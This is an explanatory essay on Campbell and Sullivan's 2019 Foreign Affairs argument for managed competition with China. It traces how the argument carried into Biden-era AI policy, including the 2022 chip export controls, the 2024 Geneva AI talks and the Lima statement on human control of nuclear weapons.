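# Campbell and Sullivan's "Competition Without Catastrophe" and US–China diplomacy on AI

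## What did Campbell and Sullivan argue in 2019?

In "Competition Without Catastrophe," an essay in the September/October 2019 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan argued that the United States should compete hard with China while accepting that the two countries will have to live with each other as major powers. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Campbell was assistant secretary of state for East Asian and Pacific affairs from 2009 to 2013, and Sullivan had headed policy planning at the State Department and served as national security adviser to Vice President Joe Biden. Both returned to government under President Biden, Sullivan as national security adviser from 2021 to 2025 and Campbell eventually as deputy secretary of state.

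Campbell and Sullivan joined a debate that had moved quickly. For about four decades, American governments had practiced engagement with China, building diplomatic and economic ties partly in the hope that those ties would change the country. By the mid-2010s, that hope had lost most of its support in Washington. President Trump's 2017 National Security Strategy declared that great-power competition had returned. RealClearWorld's *The Rise and Fall of Great-Power Competition* (2025) describes the consensus that followed, in which staying ahead of China and Russia became the main priority.

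Campbell and Sullivan accepted the change of direction, but they objected that the popular phrase "strategic competition" left unclear what the United States was competing for and what success would look like. Without clear aims, they warned, policy would drift toward "competition for competition's sake" and then into a cycle of confrontation. Critics later used that warning against Sullivan.

### Neither containment nor a grand bargain

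Campbell and Sullivan argued that the basic mistake of engagement was to assume it could fundamentally change China's political system, economy and foreign policy. Advocates of competition, they thought, risked repeating the mistake by expecting pressure to force capitulation or even collapse. Campbell and Sullivan wanted a strategy that would hold up whatever happened inside China. Its aim was coexistence, a lasting state in which both powers accept each other's presence and go on competing, on terms that favor American interests and values. The competition would have no equivalent to the end of the Cold War and would be "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved". They expected more friction in the near term, because American officials would stop treating the avoidance of friction as a goal in itself, as they had under engagement.

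Campbell and Sullivan argued that the Cold War analogy exaggerates the threat to American survival and underrates China as a long-term competitor. America's Cold War strategy was containment, which meant holding the Soviet Union in check until it collapsed. George Kennan, the diplomat who first laid out the strategy, was confident that the Soviet system would decay from within. Campbell and Sullivan saw no basis for predicting the same of China, whose Communist Party had adapted to circumstances remarkably well and often brutally. No American adversary in the previous century had reached 60 percent of US GDP, but China passed that mark in 2014, and its economy was already a quarter larger than America's in purchasing-power terms. China was also the top trading partner of more than two-thirds of the world's nations, which makes it hard to say which countries belong to which camp. The danger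 of war was lower than in the Cold War, with nothing in US–China relations to match the nuclear standoffs over Berlin and Cuba.

Other writers favored a grand bargain, in which the United States would concede China a sphere of influence in Asia in exchange for promises. Campbell and Sullivan objected that Washington might have to give up its alliances, or even the right to operate in the western Pacific, and would be using sovereign partners as bargaining chips. They also thought nobody could enforce such a deal, because a rising China would likely violate it once its power and preferences changed. The second objection is strong, but it seems to apply to other agreements with Beijing too, including some they go on to recommend. Those agreements may still work because they are small in scale. A rule against collisions, for example, benefits each navy every time its ships meet the other's,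 and a navy that breaks the rule loses that benefit at once.

### Coexistence in four domains

Campbell and Sullivan argued that the United States would have to accept that it could not easily restore its old military primacy, given the reach of Chinese weapons. China would have to accept that American forces, alliances and naval operations would remain in the region. They wanted the Pentagon to shift spending from expensive and vulnerable platforms, such as aircraft carriers, to cheaper weapons that would make Chinese commanders doubt an attack could succeed, such as unmanned underwater vehicles and guided missile submarines. On Taiwan, they hoped for no more than a tacit commitment not to alter the status quo unilaterally.

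In economics, they called for reciprocity, meaning that China's full access to major markets would depend on its willingness to reform at home. Market democracies would write common standards on matters that World Trade Organization rules leave out, such as state-owned enterprises and digital trade. China could either meet those standards or accept worse terms from more than half of the global economy. But they wrote that the most decisive factor was American domestic policy, and they urged much more public spending on research, education and infrastructure.

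In politics, Campbell and Sullivan advised Washington to promote democratic values for their own sake and to stop viewing third countries only in terms of their relations with a rival. They wanted criticism of Chinese human rights abuses, above all the detention of more than a million Uighurs, to become a routine and predictable part of the relationship. They covered global governance, the fourth domain, in the least depth. They argued that climate change, economic crises, nuclear proliferation and pandemics require some joint effort, and that if the United States retreats from international institutions, Beijing will be free to reshape their norms. In every domain, their strategy relied on allies, whose combined weight could shape China's choices in a way the United States alone could not.

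### Rules for ships and aircraft

Campbell and Sullivan's most concrete proposal was for the United States and China to make agreements in every military domain "at least as formal and detailed" as the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union had created military hotlines, codes of conduct and arms control agreements so that an accident such as a collision would not escalate to nuclear war. In 2019 the United States and China lacked similar instruments, although their forces were operating ever closer together.

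That agreement grew out of dangerous encounters in the late 1960s, when American and Soviet ships bumped one another and both navies made threatening movements. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet government accepted in November 1970, and Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the text at the Moscow summit of May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ships had to take steps to avoid collision, not interfere in the other side's formations, avoid maneuvers in heavy traffic and use accepted international signals at close quarters. Surveillance ships had to keep a safe distance from the ships they watched. Crews could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects toward them or light up their bridges, and had to warn vessels when submarines were exercising nearby. Pilots had to approach with great caution and could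 not practice attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

Under the agreement, each government also gave notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés in the two capitals passed on information about incidents, and delegations met every year to review how the rules were working. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships. The negotiators settled for general rules of conduct and set no fixed distances, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. At American insistence, the text had no rules for submarines operating against submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, and it did not limit either fleet's size or weapons.

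The IncSea accord faced a hard test in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the US Navy alleged six Soviet violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, a landing ship it had sent to observe exercises in the Barents Sea. Navy leaders considered postponing the annual review, but M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued that this would let the Soviets claim a breach of the accord, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The American delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the more lavish entertainment. John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when American officials raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". In return, the US Navy had changed some of its own procedures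 around Soviet bombers.

Lehman was judging his own service's work, and a fall in incidents after 1972 does not prove that the agreement caused it. The Harlan County episode is better evidence, but for the narrower point that two navies can keep such a forum going while relations between their governments deteriorate. Campbell and Sullivan had this in mind when they wrote that political disagreements should no longer hold the US–China military relationship hostage.

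Campbell and Sullivan conceded that Chinese leaders feared crisis communication might embolden American forces and would require giving too much authority to officers in the field. They thought these worries "may be easing". But China later froze military-to-military communication for more than a year, until Biden and Xi Jinping restarted it at their Woodside summit in November 2023, as Sullivan recounted in January 2024 at the Council on Foreign Relations event *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*.

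### Competition first, and no linkage

Campbell and Sullivan argued that Washington should lead with competition and follow with offers of cooperation. American officials, they observed, had historically tried to cooperate first and compete second, while Chinese officials had grown comfortable doing the reverse. Chinese officials also practiced linkage, making help on one issue depend on concessions on another. If Washington shows how badly it wants a climate deal, for example, Beijing can demand concessions in return, so American eagerness can shrink the room for cooperation. Campbell and Sullivan therefore wanted Washington to refuse to negotiate any link between Chinese help on global problems and concessions on American interests. They believed that many Chinese officials think in zero-sum terms and watch American power and resolve closely, so a show of firmness can matter as much as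 sincere appeals to shared interests.

Washington can refuse to trade concessions for cooperation, but it cannot stop Beijing from linking the two by withdrawing cooperation. By early 2023, according to Sullivan, China had suspended counternarcotics and climate cooperation along with military contacts. He still held that the approach had worked, because investment at home and closer alliances had created the conditions for the diplomacy that reopened these channels, and the United States had not pulled back its technology restrictions to achieve this. The record fits that account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which both governments wanted better relations after a bad year.

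An older case is more troubling for the rule. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under Trump, and Mike Gallagher, a former chair of the House committee on China, raised it in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024). They were attacking what Sullivan had come to call managed competition, which meant competing intensely while using diplomacy to prevent conflict. They wrote that President Carter tried to "de-link" arms control from Soviet actions that hurt American interests. The Soviets grew more aggressive around the world, and a wary Congress declined to ratify SALT II, the arms treaty that Carter's team had negotiated. A president can drop linkage and have the legislature restore it, a possibility that Campbell and Sullivan did not address.

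### What the essay contains on AI

AI is a minor subject in the essay, and the term "artificial intelligence" occurs four times in it:

- China's fusion of mass surveillance and AI makes its authoritarian rule more effective and makes reform or revolution harder to organize, which is one reason not to plan on collapse.
- China has invested heavily in AI, robotics, advanced manufacturing and biotechnology, and seeks dominance in these fields.
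- The United States should put public money into AI and computing power, as well as clean energy, biotechnology and basic science.
- A struggle is coming over norms for new technologies, from AI and autonomous weapons to gene-edited humans. Washington should start shaping the debate without delay and then press laggards to get in line.

The advice on technology restrictions bears on AI more than any other passage, though it does not single AI out. Campbell and Sullivan favored tighter limits on technology trade and investment in both directions, but only for technologies "critical to national security and human rights", and only in consultation with industry and other governments. They warned that overreach could split the global technology system, cut the United States off from the world's best talent and drive other countries toward China. They cited Trump's loud and largely unilateral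 campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, as a cautionary example.

Campbell and Sullivan did not propose US–China talks on AI or connect AI with the control of nuclear weapons. They also did not use the word "guardrails", a common term for agreements, rules and channels of communication meant to keep rivalry from turning into war. The idea is clearly present in their passages on hotlines and incidents at sea, but it was only later extended to AI.

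### Managed or won?

Pottinger and Gallagher had a deeper objection than the one about linkage. The United States, they wrote, "shouldn't manage the competition with China; it should win it." They accused the Biden administration of mistaking management, a method, for a goal, so that meetings became ends in themselves. Winning meant that China's rulers would give up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and that China could chart its own course "free from communist dictatorship", though they said they did not seek forcible regime change. Their proposals included raising defense spending from about 3 percent of GDP to 4 or even 5 percent and ending China's access to Western technology. They also accepted diplomacy, but noted that Reagan dealt productively with Mikhail Gorbachev only after strengthening America's position. Their view on the order of pressure and talks is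 therefore closer to Campbell and Sullivan's than their title suggests, but they disagree about what the pressure is for.

*Foreign Affairs* printed three replies and a rejoinder as *What Does America Want From China?* (2024). Rush Doshi, who had recently left Biden's National Security Council staff, took the position closest to the 2019 essay's. He argued that Pottinger and Gallagher had revived engagement's old aim of a more liberal China, and hoped that toughness would succeed where commercial ties had fallen short. He said that Chinese leaders would have little reason for restraint if they believed Washington wanted total victory, and that the end of communist rule might not produce a milder China, as Putin's Russia suggests. Doshi also argued that managing the rivalry would help the United States compete. In his view, allies are more willing to support a United States that looks responsible,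 and explaining directly what an American measure is meant to do, which he called "tactical reassurance", can keep a suspicious rival from assuming the worst.

The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss and the former deputy secretary of state James Steinberg added, in *The Perils of Estrangement*, that American pressure is as likely to entrench authoritarian rule as to weaken it. Paul Heer, formerly the US intelligence community's top East Asia analyst, disputed the diagnosis. He thought China wanted power, wealth and influence, and that its aims fell well short of breaking up the West.

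In their rejoinder, Pottinger and Gallagher weakened one piece of evidence that Campbell and Sullivan had used and Doshi had repeated. They pointed out that, by the CIA's estimate, the Soviet economy reached 57 percent of American output in the 1970s, close to the estimates of roughly 65 percent for China in 2024. The two rivals therefore differ less in relative economic size than the 60 percent threshold suggests. But Pottinger and Gallagher admitted that trade was different, and that reducing Western dependence on China would be much tougher.

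Much of the debate depends on whether pressure makes a communist government more cautious or more dangerous. Pottinger and Gallagher followed the historian Richard Pipes, who held that the Soviet regime would become less aggressive only through failure and worry about its ability to govern. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, disagrees in *Imagining the endgame of the US-China rivalry*. He notes that American coercion in 1940–41 left Japan to choose between abandoning its ambitions and fighting a suicidal war, and that Japan chose war. He also cites the Cold War historian Vladislav Zubok, who found that Reagan's belligerence strengthened the hard-liners in Moscow. A handful of cases cannot settle the question. Pottinger and Gallagher would not accept even that caution is safer between nuclear powers, since they think half-measures invite war.

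### Can a strategy do without an end state?

Mazarr, however, disagrees with the 2019 essay. He rejects both regime change and accommodation, but still thinks American strategy needs some idea of how the rivalry might end. Most rivalries do end, and he cites research in which only three great-power rivalries since 1816 lasted a century and the average was about 60 years. He argues that officials who lack such an idea cannot tell which contests matter, so they contest everything. His example is the American export controls on advanced computing and AI technology, which officials first presented as strict protection for a small number of militarily useful goods and then widened as China found workarounds. The Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.-China Relations* makes a related complaint that the word "competition" is broad enough to cover any antagonistic measure.

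In January 2024, Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, repeated the essay's warning about competition for its own sake and asked Sullivan what clear ends the administration was pursuing. Sullivan said he would not answer directly. Later in the speech, he said the competition was "simply not going to resolve in a neat and decisive end state".

He could reasonably decline to predict how the rivalry would end. Deterring an attack on Taiwan succeeds or fails each year, so a government can pursue it without knowing what will eventually become of the Communist Party. But it does need a standard for how much is enough, and the essay provides one in only some areas. In military affairs the standard is deterrence without a return to primacy, and in trade it is reciprocity. For technology the essay offers only the phrase about national security and human rights, which sets no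 obvious limit on a technology with as many uses as AI. Doshi's list of American objectives has the same gap. A government can tell whether the Indo-Pacific is free from hegemony, but the goal of "sustaining American economic and technological leadership" has no stopping point.

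## How did the Biden administration apply the argument to AI?

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and opened government talks with China on AI risk in May 2024. Sullivan has described competition and diplomacy as two parts of one strategy, and his accounts are the best evidence that the 2019 essay shaped that strategy.

### From essay to policy

In a 2026 interview, the journalist Bob Davis of The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, reminded Sullivan of the essay and asked what he had wanted to keep from Trump's China policy and what he had wanted to change. Sullivan answered that he took office with two premises: that China was determined to surpass the United States as the world's leading power, and that the two countries would have to live alongside each other however the competition turned out. Many people in Washington shared the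 first premise by then, so it is weak evidence of the essay's influence. The second is the essay's case for coexistence. Sullivan also said that the administration had to accept friction and manage it, which repeats the essay's complaint about engagement.

Sullivan had made a similar claim in January 2024, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he, Campbell and others had rethought China policy "in writing" before joining the government. They then immersed themselves in intelligence and expert analysis, he added, so the essay was not their only source.

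The evidence is weaker for AI. When Froman introduced Sullivan that evening, he listed discussions of AI among the benefits of the essay's ideas, but he was a host praising his guest. Sullivan has linked the talks to managed competition in general, but not to anything he and Campbell wrote about AI. The essay seems to have supplied the approach, which officials later extended to AI, a topic it had barely discussed.

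He has given different accounts of when the approach began. In 2025, he said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the blueprint for "the back half of the Biden administration" was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition intensively. He called competition a "chronic condition" of the relationship, similar to the essay's phrase about a condition to be managed. But in January 2024 he had said that the effort began on the day the administration took office. Both statements can be true, because many of the competitive measures came first and the intensive diplomacy started only in May 2023. The essay recommends that order, but the delay in diplomacy was partly unplanned. China froze contacts after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and a Chinese balloon over the United States set diplomacy back again in early 2023.

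### A small yard and a long lead

Sullivan explained the thinking behind the chip controls three weeks before they appeared, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech to a technology summit. He said the United States had long used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. It now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, on which many other technologies depend. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer and former Commerce Department official, called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

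The Commerce Department announced the controls on October 7, 2022, to limit how China develops, buys, makes and uses semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, according to CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). The rules covered high-end chips, the software for designing them and the machines for making them. They also applied to factories outside the United States. Washington could stop these factories from supplying China because nearly every high-end chip depends on American technology at some stage. *Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, called this the most expansive export control action in decades and concluded that it was meant to slow China's development dramatically or even freeze it.

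Some critics expected the opposite effect. As CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* summarizes their case, Chinese chip designers had struggled to win customers at home because the American companies Nvidia and AMD sold better products. Without customers, the Chinese designers could not reach the scale they needed to catch up. Blocking American sales would give them those customers.

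A month after the speech, Sullivan was using a different phrase, "small yard, high fence". The yard is the small set of high-end technologies with national security uses that the United States refuses to sell to China, and the fence is the strict restrictions on them. Davis told Sullivan that this seemed quite different from seeking the largest possible lead. The two phrases are compatible if the United States seeks that lead only in the technologies inside the yard. Sullivan said that Chinese companies could still buy many American chips for gaming and electronics, and that the controls covered the processors important for training the most advanced AI models.

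He also gave the small yard a diplomatic purpose. By leaving most trade alone, Washington would show that it could escalate but was choosing not to, giving China a reason to retaliate cautiously. China restricted exports of germanium and gallium, two metals used in chipmaking, but Sullivan called that response "quite manageable".

AI makes it hard to say what belongs inside the yard. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, told Sullivan that defenders of the controls kept changing their aim. At first they wanted to deny China advanced weapons, and then frontier AI models. Now they hoped that the United States could at least run ten times as many AI agents as China. Labenz said Chinese citizens might reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to deny them AI doctors. Sullivan replied that it did not, and that he did not expect the controls to have that effect. But he agreed that generative AI had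 changed the administration's view of what belonged inside the yard. He argued that nobody could enforce a rule that allowed chips for one purpose and banned them for another, because China's technology companies have deep ties to its military.

That is a sensible answer about enforcement, but it removes the limit implied by the word "small". If civilian and military uses cannot be separated, the controls affect more activity with every new use of AI, even if the list of banned chips stays short.

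The controls therefore only partly match the essay, in which Campbell and Sullivan favored something close to a small yard but not the largest possible lead. Sullivan also credits the first Trump administration with pioneering the method when it kept China from buying the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are used to produce the most advanced chips. In the 2022 speech, he said that sanctions on Russia had shown export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. His earlier statements gave Chinese officials a reason to doubt him when he said in January 2024 that the measures were "not about holding anybody back".

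### Woodside and its two readouts

Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the administration pushed hard to get AI safety onto the leaders' agenda. Beijing was unreceptive at first, partly because of the export controls. Chinese officials became receptive once they saw that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership, and that they would give up little by agreeing.

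Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House published its summary of the meeting, or readout, as *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023).

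| | White House | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. | AI is an area of common interest and cooperation, alongside climate change, counternarcotics and science. The governments will hold talks on it. |
| Competition | The two countries are competing and must manage the competition responsibly. | Competition between major countries cannot solve their problems or the world's. |
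| Technology restrictions | The United States will keep its advanced technology from being used against its security, without unduly limiting trade. | Export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and Washington should take steps to lift its sanctions. |

Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, noticed at once that China's wording on AI was vaguer than the White House's. The White House had announced a meeting about AI safety, while Beijing had announced one about AI in general. Beijing also wanted Washington to stop calling the relationship between the two countries a competition.

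Both governments reported that the leaders had stressed "finding a way to live alongside each other peacefully". This is weak evidence of the 2019 essay's influence, even though the phrase sounds like the essay. Officials from the two governments had worked on common principles since the previous year, and Xi used "peaceful coexistence" at Woodside as his own term. He did not mean the essay's kind of coexistence, in which the competition continues.

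### Seven hours in Geneva

Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in April 2024 to hold the talks the following month. Shortly before the talks, an American official told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. This position applied to chips the essay's refusal to trade concessions in one area for cooperation in another.

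The Japan Times reported that the delegations met for seven hours at a Geneva hotel on May 14, with roughly nine officials on each side. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

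According to the White House, the Americans stressed that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to the Chinese readout, translated by the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese side called for the United Nations to lead on global AI governance and protested against American restrictions. The two sides reached no agreement.

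Sullivan had said in January that the administration was not interested in "dialogue just for dialogue's sake". Geopolitechs described the Geneva talks in almost the same words, though it counted a calm discussion as a success in itself. Harjani (2024), in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*, likewise thought that the meeting set an important precedent and had never been aimed at substantive outcomes. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University analyst quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, proposed the harder test of whether the talks would continue. The governments held no second round while Biden was in office.

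Participants later gave a more discouraging account. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (May 2026) that the Chinese officials had dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan told the paper that Chinese officials had found loss of control "a bit abstract", and that they naturally suspect a trap when Americans propose limits on any capability. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, gives the same account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*.

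These accounts come largely from the American side, two years after the event, and several appeared in arguments about what Trump should do next. The official delegation lists also complicate these accounts, since the Chinese side included agencies that regulate AI and fund research on it. But one earlier observation supports the claim of a mismatch. Within days of the meeting, Geopolitechs pointed out that Beijing had put its North America department in charge, although the arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance. That suggests Chinese leaders saw the meeting mainly as part of their relations with Washington.

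The Chinese officials' real view of the danger is less clear. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that China was as uninterested in human-level AI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed. Sullivan describes the meeting more favorably in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), where he writes that it produced no significant results but that the two sides identified areas of risk needing further work.

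The two governments found agreement easier at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Each resolution reflected its lead sponsor's priorities. The Chinese one sought a "non-discriminatory" environment for developing countries, according to DesPardes' *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, wording that suited Beijing's complaint about export controls. General Assembly resolutions are not binding on states, so each government could support the other's without changing its own policy.

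### Did the chip controls undercut the talks?

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2023 but has since concluded that they failed. He told The Wire China in 2026 that he had about 30 conversations about AI during eight days in China, and that people brought up safety before he did. Friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect the opposite. He estimated that Chinese labs were only six months behind American ones. He argued that the controls had not kept China from powerful AI, but that China could hardly see them as anything except aggression, which "can't be constructive" for dialogue. He would not drop the controls unilaterally, but he would consider loosening them in exchange for an agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists.

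Mallaby admits that his evidence is limited, and his own translator warned him that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything but accelerate. Conversations in 2026 also cannot establish what Chinese officials would have discussed in 2024 without the controls. Gewirtz's recollection is more direct evidence, because he names the controls as one reason for Beijing's first refusal. But Beijing agreed to the talks in 2023, the same year Washington updated the controls and explained them to Chinese officials without pulling back. The controls probably delayed the talks and certainly gave the Chinese delegation something else to talk about. It is less clear whether they crowded out a serious discussion of runaway AI, because officials who found the subject abstract may have had little to say about it anyway.

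Sullivan first replies that the controls work. He told The Wire China that China wants them removed "because they are effective". That inference is weak, since governments also protest against measures that hurt them but fail to achieve their purpose. The shortage of computing power is better evidence. Sullivan says the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek would name it as his main obstacle, and McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. McGuire puts China eight months behind. He and Mallaby nearly agree on the size of the gap, but disagree about how much it matters and whether tighter controls could widen it to the 18 or 24 months that McGuire thinks possible. Sullivan concedes that the story of how a lead in chips becomes a lasting lead in AI "is yet to be fully written".

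He has also pointed out that critics who say the controls threaten China so badly that it might lash out often also say the controls are useless. This is a fair point against predictions of war, but it doesn't refute Mallaby's argument, because restrictions can disrupt important companies and sour relations without keeping a country from building powerful models.

Sullivan's second reply is that intense competition makes diplomacy essential. He writes that as both militaries adopt AI and shorten the time for decisions, a system becomes more likely to start or escalate a conflict by accident. He adds that terrorists could use AI against either country. This explains why both governments need talks, but not why Beijing should hold them on Washington's terms.

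McGuire tries to supply that missing step. He argues that China will accept limits only when it faces a wide and growing American lead and fears what American AI could do to it, so Washington should tighten the controls and keep them out of the talks. He notes that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis. But that crisis frightened both governments, and his plan relies on frightening only China's. By the time of the Geneva talks, the controls had been in force for 19 months, and the visible result was that China complained about them. McGuire can answer that they were full of loopholes, and nobody has yet tested the stricter version.

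### Refusing linkage when the other side insists on it

Washington got its meeting without giving up any restrictions. Singer writes that it rejected "chips for safety", the idea of easing China's access to chips in return for safety commitments. But it could not control how the Chinese delegation used the seven hours.

The administration also ignored the essay's warning about showing eagerness, since the Americans were the ones pushing hard for dialogue on AI. Isaac Kardon, writing with Huang and Sheehan, says Beijing has exploited such eagerness in military relations by suspending contacts to show displeasure and later offering to resume them as a "concession". Beijing could use the same tactic on AI with a government that badly wants a dialogue.

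MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, suggest avoiding the bargain. Following Sheehan, they propose "parallel" action, in which technical experts exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, and each government adopts what it finds useful for its own reasons. Neither government's safety measures would depend on the other's, so neither could demand concessions in return for them. MacCarthy and Schonander would also bar Washington from using the talks to hold back Chinese AI, which American officials may find harder to accept than the rest.

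This seems the most promising way to refuse linkage, but it works only for some requests. China has its own reasons to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but not to accept limits on catching up with the United States. If Washington asks for those limits, Beijing will want something in return.

Xi has at times asked for more than concessions on chips. When Sullivan visited Beijing in 2024, Xi told him that they must first settle whether the two countries were "rivals or partners", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Rejects US Theory of Great Power Competition*. Taken literally, that would have delayed every agreement until Washington gave up the idea of managed competition. Yet within months Xi joined Biden in a statement on human control of nuclear weapons, with the chip controls still in place.

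## What did Biden and Xi agree about AI and nuclear weapons in 2024?

Biden and Xi held their last meeting of Biden's presidency in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not mention AI and is linked to it only by its placement between a sentence on AI safety and one on developing military AI prudently. Sullivan made the link explicit that day in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He called it an important statement about AI and nuclear doctrine, and said it reflected how the two countries could manage risk responsibly even while competing.

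### Matching statements

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts of the meeting. In the main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the presidents "stressed" the need for human control, in a sentence that otherwise matches the American one. It omits the American lines on the risks of AI systems and on prudence in military AI. A few hours later, a ministry spokesperson listed both among the leaders' "common understandings" in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The two governments therefore seem to have agreed on the text, even if Beijing gave the risks less prominence.

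The two sides agreed less about what "guardrails" meant. American officials used the word for rules and channels of communication. In the main Chinese readout, Xi said the most important guardrails in the relationship were four red lines that Washington must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and China's right to development.

The Lima pledge is a pair of matching political statements. The two governments did not sign a treaty, define "human control" or "the decision", or set up a way to check compliance. This was predictable, because a year earlier Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) had found no sign that either government would accept binding limits on its use of AI, and noted that US law arguably prevents a president from making that commitment without Congress.

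The 2024 agreement is also far less formal and detailed than the Incidents at Sea accord, which Campbell and Sullivan had taken as their model in 2019. Each navy's crews could see the other's violations of that accord, but nobody outside a nuclear headquarters can watch its software at work. Nuclear states have also been consistently reluctant to disclose details of these systems, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a 2026 analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

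### Why it took so long

Sullivan had announced in June 2023 that he wanted a global accord under which AI could never authorize the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Days before the Woodside summit that November, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that two sources expected the presidents to go further and ban AI both in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads.

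The presidents made no such pledge at Woodside, and they did not set up formal talks on AI in nuclear command and control. That system consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and carry out the order. According to Lawfare, Sullivan would instead keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* judged the American goal too ambitious because the two governments seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI. Washington had also already committed to human control, so it could not offer that commitment in exchange for China's.

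The United States also had to consider countries other than China. In February 2023, the State Department had included a promise about nuclear weapons in a declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to endorse. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. According to Breaking Defense, Bonnie Jenkins, the department's ambassador-at-large for arms control, said the United States removed the passage so that it would not become a "stumbling block" for other states.

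Four events in 2024 preceded the agreement in Lima:

- **May:** Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French position. *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* covers the appeal, along with a bill in Congress to put human control into law.
- **July:** China suspended arms control talks with the United States. It canceled a working group meeting in protest against an American arms sale to Taiwan, according to heise online's *USA and China*.
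- **August:** Sullivan visited Beijing for 14 hours of meetings. He told reporters about work toward another round of AI talks but did not mention a nuclear pledge, according to the White House transcript. He also met General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces, which no American official had done in eight years. The two governments had been working toward the Lima meeting since that visit, a White House official said in November.
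- **September:** About 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a nonbinding text on military AI that called for human control of actions concerning nuclear weapons use. China did not sign, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported.

Sullivan writes that the delay came from Chinese officials' inherent skepticism of American proposals to reduce risk and from Russia's opposition to similar language in multilateral bodies, which meant that an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Sullivan negotiated the pledge, so he has some reason to stress how hard it was, but the canceled meeting and China's refusal in Seoul support his account.

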